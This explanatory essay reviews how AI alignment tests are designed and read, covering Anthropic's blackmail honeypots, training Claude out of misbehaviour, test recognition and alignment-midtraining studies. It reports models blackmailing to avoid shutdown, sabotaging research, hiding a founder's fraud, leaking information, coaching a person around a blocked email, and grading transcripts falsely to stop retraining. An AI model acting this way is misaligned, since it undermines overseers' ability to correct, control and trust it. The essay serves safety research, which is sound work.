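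*DarwinX* includes a test closer to the third level. A web-browsing harness evolved on 300 invented tasks and was then tested on 1,260 real benchmark tasks in ten applications. Its overall success rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, counting any run that broke the rules as a failure. One application, Gmail, had no counterpart among the practice tasks, and success there rose from 25.0% to 98.3% on 60 tasks. This is much stronger evidence of transfer than three extra command-line tasks. The practice tasks did include a related application for managing Gmail accounts and contacts, however, so Gmail was not entirely unfamiliar.

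A held-out benchmark can still cover the same domain as the practice tasks. Xu took a harness that GPT-5.6 Sol had evolved and tested it on five benchmarks that were not used to evolve it. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, tests software repair, as does SWE-Bench Pro, which supplied some of the practice tasks. The average score across the five benchmarks rose by 12.5 points, mostly because the score on BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent answers questions by searching a large collection of documents, rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness had crashed on 65 of the BrowseComp-Plus tasks because search results were too long for the model. The evolved harness shortened long outputs and answered 57 of those 65 tasks correctly.

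That repair carried over to an unseen benchmark, and its cause is clear, but the result supports a narrower claim than the 12.5-point average suggests. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. An evolved fix helps on a new benchmark if the same fault occurs there, and most of these benchmarks rarely triggered it.

### Agents with a stable set of tasks

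Many agents never need to generalise this far, which is a good reason not to demand broad tests of every agent. If a shop's agent only handles refund requests, its score on an unfamiliar benchmark doesn't matter. The shop needs a fresh in-family test with the same mix of requests that customers send. Repairing known failures is also valuable if exactly the same requests come back, as with the transit chatbot that must know the price of a monthly pass.

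However, a high repair rate can't replace the in-family test. Zhao and colleagues' agents practised and were tested in the same environments, and some did worse on new tasks there after repairing old ones. The shop could have the same problem if its agent turned a correction for one unusual refund into a rule for every customer.

An edit for one part of a stable set can also damage another part. After GPT-5.6 Sol had evolved its harness on five benchmarks, Xu let it continue on a new one, Claw-Eval, and mixed in 20 old tasks per round to protect what it could already do. The final update added a rule that made one category of tasks on GAIA2, an earlier benchmark, impossible to complete, and the agent's GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. None of the 20 old tasks in that round belonged to the affected category, so they could not reveal the damage. A team that relies on a stable set has to test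 every important kind of task in it, including rare ones.

The set needs stable interfaces as well as stable tasks. If a supplier replaces the shop's refund software, the requests may stay the same while the interface changes. Wei and colleagues' results make this a reasonable concern, though they don't establish how much a change of interface alone would reduce performance.

A test score applies only to the version tested, and a self-evolving agent keeps changing. If a shop running such an agent used the same test to accept or reject each edit, the score would gradually become too high. But a busy shop receives new requests every day, so it can set some aside before each update and use them to test the new version.

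## Claude and the blackmail tests

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published experiments in which its Claude language models worked as assistants at fictional companies. In one, Claude read the company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut Claude down. Claude often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and so did models from other developers.

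A test like this is called a *honeypot*. It gives the model a goal and an unethical way of achieving it, then measures how often the model uses that way. Anthropic later added scenarios in which the model can sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. Anthropic also has a broader test, the automated alignment assessment. An AI auditor acts out several hundred varied scenarios with the model, and another AI grades the transcripts for deception, help with misuse and many other behaviours.

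In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used both tests to compare ways of training Claude out of such behaviour. Most of their experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had finished their initial training on general text before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the text could not have described it.

Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of runs across the three kinds of honeypot. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. They think that when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. As evidence, they report that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

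### Training on similar dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues first trained on scenarios that closely resembled the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, and used another model to discard responses in which Claude took the unethical option. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%.

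Next the researchers changed the responses. They gave Claude extra instructions while it generated them, such as to oppose deception and to argue openly against unfair rules but let people decide, and then removed the instructions before training. The new responses tended to explain why the unethical option was wrong, where earlier ones had often just declined it. The best of eight sets of instructions lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1%.

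| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions in honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, bad responses removed | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

For the models trained on similar dilemmas, the honeypot score is close to a held-in check. No test item was in the training data, but the training scenarios had the same structure as the test. The honeypot score improved, but Kutasov and colleagues report that this training did not reduce misaligned behaviour in the broader assessment.

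The paper describes a similar pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

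Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn that training near a test can stop it from detecting a problem that is still there. If blackmail is one symptom of a general willingness to do harm to achieve a goal, a developer who trains away the blackmail can no longer use it to detect that willingness. They make an exception for narrow faults, such as weakness to one jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). The behaviour in the test is then the whole problem, so fixing it directly makes sense. But developers have to know that the fault is narrow, and if one jailbreak works, similar ones may work too.

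### Advice to people with dilemmas

The last row of the table comes from training data in which the user faces the dilemma. The user asks for advice about a situation where breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would help achieve a reasonable goal, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure because the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Claude has no tools in these conversations, and nobody threatens to shut it down.

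A model trained on three million tokens of this advice did as well on the honeypots as one trained on 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas. The opening summary of *Teaching Claude Why* gives the resulting rate as zero, but its later figures imply about 1%. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of the broader assessment, ahead of both models trained on similar dilemmas.

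To produce the advice, Claude first wrote a scenario based on part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. It then revised the user's question, drafted an answer, and rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Skipping the revision of the question made little difference, and the rate of misaligned actions was 2%. Skipping the final rewrite raised the rate to 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

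Kutasov and colleagues describe no rewrite of the answers to the similar dilemmas, so the two datasets differed both in how closely they resembled the test and in how carefully Claude had prepared the answers. The experiment therefore shows that data far from the test can work very well, but not that the distance made it better. Rewriting the answers to the similar dilemmas in the same way would help to separate the two explanations.

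### How independent the tests were

For the model trained on advice, the honeypots meet only one of the two conditions for a held-out battery. They lie outside the training family, but their scores influenced development. Kutasov and colleagues used the scores to compare datasets, and they call trying many variants one of the most important parts of the work. Luck in choosing among a dozen or so datasets can hardly explain a fall in the honeypot score from 22% to about 1%, so this selection probably didn't make the result look much better than it is.

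The researchers also designed the advice data with this failure in mind. They first gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked it for relevant principles from the constitution. So although the honeypots were new to the trained model, its developers already knew about them. The result is good evidence that such advice can fix a known failure in a very different setting, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody has described yet.

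The broader assessment helps here because it covers many more kinds of behaviour, although its scores may also have influenced some choices. Anthropic chooses the scenarios, and Claude models have done much of the auditing and grading, so the assessment may share blind spots with the training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a related concern about Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, arguing that if the model were misaligned, the assessment would probably also be less reliable than other evidence suggests.

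Anthropic has partly addressed the problem of Claude grading Claude. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the testing report released with the model, includes a second audit with 111 scenarios, in which models from OpenAI and Google also served as auditors and graders. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the safest model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Grader bias is therefore a less likely explanation for its good results, but Anthropic still chose the scenarios.

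### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also had some success with training data that looked even less like the tests. They took a model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant and trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail. After a small amount of ordinary chat training, the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories.

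Among the models trained this way, those that knew the constitution better also tended to answer open questions about values better and to blackmail less, although a model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks. Even in Opus 4.5, the beliefs that models attributed to Claude still differed from those they gave as their own. OpenAI has reported a contrasting result using its own documents.

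In another experiment, the researchers took chat exercises in which users make harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the task. Honeypot scores improved somewhat faster when training included these versions, which suggests that some of the original failure came from how uniform the safety training was.

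### When the model recognises the test

All of these results depend on the assumption that Claude behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a situation looked like a test, and in about 13% of the automated audits it refused or objected for that reason. Before Sonnet 4.5's release, the UK AI Security Institute found such remarks, unprompted, in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found clear references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo saw no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5 on tasks where other models deceived up to 12% of the time, but could not rule out that recognising the tests was part of the reason.

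Anthropic tried to measure how much recognition mattered by suppressing it inside the model. The researchers looked for directions in the network's internal activity associated with tests or fiction. For example, they subtracted the activity produced by "The following is a real scenario" from the activity produced by "The following is a fictional scenario". If $v$ is the resulting direction and $h$ the model's activity at some point in the text, they replaced $h$ with

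$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. They did this with 14 directions on several sets of tests.

| Test | Remarked on being tested | Misaligned, unaltered | Misaligned, recognition suppressed | Sonnet 4, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots much like those in training | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
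| Framing for financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

Suppressing random directions produced no misaligned actions on the first set, so the effect wasn't due to disturbance alone. Anthropic could not rule out that some of the recognition directions also carried information about ethics. In later work on the original scenario, suppressing recognition raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Recognition seems to explain part of the improvement, but the altered model still did better than Sonnet 4 on both sets where the system card allows a comparison.

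This problem affects held-in and held-out tests alike. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of test cases, misbehaves at a rate $m_1$ when it does and at a rate $m_0$ when it doesn't. The test measures

$$m = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0,$$

but in real use developers mostly care about $m_0$. In the first set, Sonnet 4.5 failed to remark on the test in fewer than 20 of the 100 cases. With no failures in 20 cases, the 95% upper bound on $m_0$ is about 14%, compared with about 3% for all 100 cases. In the research sabotage set, it remarked on the test every time, so that set puts no limit on $m_0$ at all.

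Even the 14% figure is based on the assumption that a model which doesn't mention a test hasn't noticed it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo questions this assumption in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, asking how far anyone can trust the other 80% of runs if a model mentions the test in 20%.

If a model can recognise every test, developers can't tell from its score whether it always behaves well or only when it suspects a test. Test items further from the training data don't necessarily help, because an unfamiliar and dramatic situation may look more artificial than a familiar one. Developers would need test cases that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence from real use.

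Anthropic monitored about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions during internal coding work and found no increase in worrying behaviour over earlier models. It also found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suspects that noticing a test just brings ethical principles to mind. But ordinary coding rarely gives a model a reason to blackmail anyone, so the monitoring shows little about how the model would behave in extreme situations.

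Anthropic expects that the remarks are related to the model's wider safety training, which by then covered behaviour similar to some of the tests. Sonnet 4.5 made similar remarks during training. But when the UK institute asked it directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models. Training may have made the model pay more attention to signs of a test without making it better at recognising tests.

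Honeypot training can't be the whole explanation, because later models recognise tests too. Anthropic withheld its full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5, which had that training. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had recognised all three kinds of scenario and that the results could not be trusted to represent real behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6, which had no honeypot training, can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't say so. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of Anthropic's report on a later model, Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7, although one auditing tool showed the opposite.

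OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* reports that safety training cut scheming by a factor of 30 in o3 and o4-mini, but that the models also became more aware of their situation.

### Whether to train on the situations that matter most

Some alignment researchers would train models directly on many of the most important decisions, such as whether to evade human control or how to use an opportunity to gain power. They would vary the setting, length and details so that the model learns what the cases have in common. Without such training, developers are hoping that good behaviour in small everyday tasks will extend to far higher-stakes situations. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, which gives this view some support. Important situations could likewise be a small part of training, so including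 them might take little extra work.

The main objection is that once a developer has trained on every important kind of situation it can think of, it has none left for a held-out test. A good score on any of them then shows only that the training worked for that kind of situation. The training may also teach something narrower than intended. A model that practises honesty only where somebody can check its answers may learn to be honest only when somebody can check. Critics point to Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots and also came to recognise tests more often.

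Supporters can reply that those scenarios were too alike, and that more varied ones would be harder to recognise as exercises. The experiment with unused tools shows that variety can improve honeypot scores, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report whether it also reduced recognition.

A developer could get some of both benefits by leaving one kind of important situation out of training at a time, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did with kinds of image, and then training the released model on all of them. The results would measure how well the training method transfers, but not the released model itself. For the image classifiers, this approach generally did worse than a held-in check. The tests would still have to be realistic enough that the model didn't recognise them as tests.

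The risk of using blackmail scenarios only for testing depends largely on how well principles transfer from other training. Developers lose little if training a model on advice about power grids reliably prevents blackmail. But if that training fails in even one catastrophic situation, they may regret not having trained on that situation directly.

### New scenarios in summer 2026

Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the honeypot tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested these models and others in four new kinds of simulated situation. They ran three of the scenarios 20 times per model.

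| Claude model | Interfered with an experiment and told the team | Altered company records to hide a founder's fraud | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In the first scenario, the model objects to an experiment on another AI. The Claude models interfered without permission in 39 of 100 runs but never hid it, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce failures, and adjusted them while watching particular models, including Opus 4.5. The rates therefore probably overstate how often this happens in everyday use, and the researchers warn against using them to rank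 models.

They also didn't run these scenarios on any Claude model from before the new training. The results show that the new training didn't eliminate harmful actions in unfamiliar situations, but without that baseline they can't show whether it made such actions rarer.

The count of disclosures missed some failures. In one run of the third scenario, Opus 4.5 believed that its company had published a misleading safety claim. Management told it to drop the matter, and the software blocked its email to outsiders. The model then gave a hesitant employee the evidence and drafted a message that she posted to researchers at other companies. Runs like this aren't counted as disclosures because the model sent nothing out itself, and Lynch and colleagues have no reliable automatic way to detect such coaching.

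Claude's motive in this run was moral, as in the experiment it objected to, whereas the original blackmail tests mostly concerned an AI protecting itself or its goal. Training a model to reason about ethics could plausibly reduce failures driven by self-protection or goal protection without reducing those driven by moral motives. It might even encourage morally motivated failures, but these case studies don't test that.

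The fourth situation is directly relevant to the automated assessment. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. With the same transcripts, the figure was 16.7% when it was told that the opposite label would be used this way. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%.

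Four models from other companies were wrong in 1.1% to 14.4% of attempts under the first prompt. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to think are right. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in most of the other attempts.

The bias also appeared when Claude models ran whole audits and labelled the results themselves. When told that a "non-compliant" label would lead to retraining, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its audits and Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled seven of ten. Neither made this mistake when the consequence was reversed. Developers can avoid telling a grader what its labels are for, but it may guess, so those who use Claude to grade Claude should check a sample of its labels against labels from people or other companies' models.

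## OpenAI's alignment documents tested at three distances

The text that language models learn from includes novels about AIs that kill people and research papers about AIs that deceive them. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that such material had contributed to Claude's blackmail. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly. Its hypothesis, *self-fulfilling misalignment*, is that a model trained on many accounts of AIs deceiving people learns to predict that AI assistants will do this, and then behaves that way when its instructions say it is an AI assistant.

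The researchers trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of general text. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, written as news articles, research papers, stories and film plots in which an AI faces a choice. The AIs behave well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The researchers based the documents on 2,671 test questions, each of which describes a scenario and offers one aligned action and one tempting misaligned action. They wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, which were based on textbook chapters about AI safety.

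| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions behind the documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| General text only | 45% | 40% |
| General text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| General text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| General text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The first column of results is close to a held-in check, because each question's scenario was also the plot of about 2,800 documents in each set. The textbook questions were new, but they had the same two-choice format and the same AI model wrote them. The fall from 40% to 6% shows that the effect extends to new scenarios of this kind. It shows little about conversations or tool use, which models this small could hardly manage.

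The effect also persisted after ordinary chat training. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the model trained only on general text. But Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily to teach models to reason.

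### Three runs with the same reasoning training

*Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining on general text and the later training that produces an assistant or a reasoning model. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a smaller, selected body of text. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only at the very end of the base model's training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Developers can therefore try the method on a model they already have.

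In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues did this with three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens). Another was trained on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and the third did not go through this stage.

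All three versions then went through the same reasoning training, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect. The three versions scored about the same on tests of science and programming, so general ability probably doesn't explain the differences in their alignment scores.

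| Test | Relation to the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions behind the documents | Same scenarios | Good-AI version best, bad-AI version worst |
| Textbook questions | New scenarios, same format | Same order, smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests | Open answers, mostly on other subjects | The two document versions about equal on five tests |
| Two groups of agentic tests | Tools and coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

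Some of the chat tests checked whether a model followed OpenAI's rules for its models. Others used real ChatGPT conversations that the researchers had picked because they tend to elicit deception. The agentic tests gave a model opportunities to secretly break rules, underperform on purpose, or cheat on coding problems that have no honest solution.

Testing at several distances from the documents helps explain the null result on the agentic tests, which were the furthest away. The questions closest to the documents serve as a manipulation check. The three versions of the model answered them differently even after the reasoning training, so the documents had changed the model and the change had lasted. The agentic tests could also detect change, since further reinforcement learning shifted their scores more than the choice of documents did. The most likely explanation is therefore that the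 documents' effect is real but doesn't extend to the behaviour measured by the agentic tests.

"Distance" is a judgement here, though. An agentic test changes the subject, format and length of the task all at once, so the pattern can't show which change weakened the effect.

The pattern had exceptions. The good-AI version behaved better than the bad-AI version on the blackmail test. That test may be closer in subject to the documents than most of the other chat tests, because Tice and colleagues' scenarios include AIs that could avoid being shut down. But a test about removing safety oversight also seems close, and the two versions did about equally well on it. The bad-AI version did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs affecting human well-being. Among the agentic tests, the good-AI version scored best on the tests for colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, and worst on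 the test of checking long documents. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since each version had only one training run.

### What the badly behaved AIs reveal

On every chat test, the version trained on stories about good AIs and the version trained on stories about bad AIs both scored at least as well as the version that skipped midtraining. The two kinds of stories had much the same effect. If OpenAI had compared only the good-AI version with the version that skipped midtraining, it would probably have concluded that stories about good AIs make a model better behaved in conversation.

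A simple calculation separates the two influences. Let $B$ be the rate of misaligned behaviour without documents, $A$ the rate after documents about good AIs, and $M$ the rate after documents about bad ones. Suppose that reading any such documents changes the rate by $c$, and that the conduct they describe lowers or raises it by a further $d$. Then

$$A = B + c - d, \qquad M = B + c + d,$$

which gives

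$$d = \frac{M-A}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{A+M}{2} - B.$$

On OpenAI's chat tests, $A$ and $M$ were mostly about equal, so $d$ is near zero and any improvement comes from $c$. The same calculation for Tice and colleagues' textbook questions gives $d = 17$ points and $c = -17$ points. On these assumptions, half of the fall from 40% to 6% came from the good conduct in the documents, and the other half came from something that both sets of documents share.

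The calculation assumes that good and bad examples are equally powerful, which may be false. A model that already expects AIs to misbehave may learn little from more examples of misbehaviour. However, after chat training, Tice and colleagues' bad-AI model also behaved better than the model trained only on general text, which suggests a shared effect.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents make alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. Alternatively, a model trained on hundreds of millions of tokens about AI safety may be better at recognising a safety test, which OpenAI did not control for. OpenAI also did not include a version trained on 340 million tokens about something else, so the extra training alone could have had some effect.

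### Anthropic's documents and model specs

Anthropic's results with documents look much better. Besides the fall in blackmail from 65% to 19%, Kutasov and colleagues report that a mixture of more than 300 million tokens lowered the rate from over 60% to 25%. They also report that more documents generally meant less blackmail. Even 14 million tokens of stories about good AIs, with no other documents, significantly reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots.

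The two laboratories disagree less than it appears from these numbers. Blackmail is one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI's models trained on the documents did substantially better than the model trained without them. Anthropic also compared models trained with and without documents, but reports no model trained on documents about a badly behaved Claude. Some of its improvement could therefore come from the documents' subject rather than the conduct they describe.

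*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellows programme, provides better evidence that content matters. A model spec is a document like Claude's constitution. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, each on documents about a different spec. Both specs contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one attributed them to a preference for affordable things and the other to a preference for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese.

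The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The chats were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. As in CoinRun, the training examples alone couldn't determine what the model would learn to value. The documents did so without any examples from the new subjects, which makes them a possible remedy.

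Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. They wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals, trained two larger models on 41 million tokens of documents about it, and then trained them on short conversations that followed the spec. The tests resembled the blackmail scenario, with each model acting as an email agent facing replacement. Averaged over four training runs, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced the rate nearly as much.

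The test was very different in form from the training, because the conversations involved no tools. But as with Anthropic's advice data, the researchers had this kind of failure in mind when they wrote the spec.

The content of the spec also mattered. Models trained on a spec that only listed rules sometimes reinterpreted the safety rules to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of cases, but in 2% when the spec also explained the values behind each rule. A spec of about the same length that added detailed sub-rules instead lowered the rate only to 12%.

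But more training on conversations can make the documents unnecessary. One model trained on up to 80,000 conversations with written-out reasoning reached almost zero misbehaviour with or without the documents. Li and colleagues conclude that the method may add little after heavy reasoning training, the kind OpenAI used. They also note that a test can't settle the question if both versions of the model score near zero on it.

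Results from a third laboratory, Google DeepMind, fall in between. Its researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about the traits they wanted it to have and on chats that displayed those traits. The chats helped on all four outside tests, and the documents helped on most of them. The models could list the traits before they reliably acted on them. The team spent many weeks on midtraining before it got positive results.

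### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues | Li and colleagues, email-agent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | AIs choosing well or badly in fictional scenarios | Claude's constitution, and stories about good AIs | A spec on self-preservation, with reasons |
| Amount | 340 million tokens | Up to about 350 million | 41 million |
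| Later training | Reasoning, with no safety training | A little general chat, then safety training in some experiments | Conversations that follow the spec |
| Main tests | Questions, chat and agentic tests | Honeypots, questions about values, broader assessment | Email agent facing replacement |
| Comparison | No documents, opposite documents | No documents | No documents, conversations only |

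The documents themselves are a more plausible explanation than the amount of text, because Li and colleagues got a large effect with about an eighth as much text as OpenAI used. OpenAI's documents describe what various fictional AIs do, while many of Anthropic's describe Claude by name and explain the principles behind its conduct. A model may apply a description to itself more readily when the description names it. One of the people who worked on OpenAI's documents also said that making them took only about three days, and expects better ones to work better on agentic tests.

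Later training could matter as much. Li and colleagues' conversations showed the model how to act on what it had read, and Anthropic's safety training rewarded conduct in line with the constitution, but OpenAI's mathematics and coding tasks did neither. Leaving out safety training made the documents' own effect easier to see, but the study therefore can't show whether the documents would have made safety training more effective.

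Smaller details, such as model size, may matter too. Tice and Korbak, who are on opposite sides of the disagreement, both worked on *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). The team used 300 million tokens of documents to teach a model that bad behaviour belongs only to a special mode marked by an invented word, then trained it to give dangerous advice in that mode. Outside the mode, 17% of its answers on new kinds of test were misaligned, compared with 41% for a model given the same advice training without the documents. But the method worked reliably only in a model with 120 billion parameters, not in smaller and larger models of the same family. A plain instruction during the advice training, with no special documents, worked at least as well overall.

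OpenAI has since had more success by training directly on behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding good behaviour in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the subjects used in training. This suggests that OpenAI's models can learn alignment that carries over to new subjects, but the study didn't test alignment documents.

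### An experiment that could decide

To find out which difference matters, someone would have to start from one base model and vary the documents and the later training separately. The five sets of documents could be Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, their documents about bad AIs, Anthropic's constitution documents, an equally detailed set about an AI with contrary principles, and unrelated text of the same length. Models trained on each set would then get either OpenAI's reasoning training or Anthropic's safety training, which makes ten combinations, or thirty training runs if each is run three times to measure chance variation. All the models would take the same tests, from multiple-choice questions to agentic tasks.

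If the constitution documents kept their advantage after reasoning training and the fictional scenarios did not, the type of document would explain the laboratories' disagreement. If the effects of both faded after reasoning training but lasted through safety training, the later training would explain it. If both reduced blackmail but neither affected the agentic coding tests, the laboratories would mainly have been measuring different things.

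In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment so far, set in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, others read about dispatchers who minimise cost, and a control group read unrelated text. The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 assignments where both motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on assignments where the motives conflict. After 190 million tokens of documents, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about minimising cost. In this setting, the documents' content determined which motive the model learned.

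The effect was easy to undo. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments with ones that favoured low cost, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The kind of later training also mattered. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over the control when the model learned from worked examples, but by only 8 points when it learned the same task by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. These results support the view that later training explains part of the disagreement between the laboratories, but Baines and colleagues trained most versions only once, and the task is much simpler than real safety problems.

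The researchers also tested rules that the models had read about but never seen in the later training. Even when every training assignment followed the charter, the largest model obeyed two such rules only 53% of the time, compared with 19% in the control group. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

Ordering the tests by distance can also mislead. The charter model that had switched to choosing the cheapest crew still recited the charter in conversation and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as the model that still followed the charter. Testing the two models only in conversation would not have revealed the difference in their choices.
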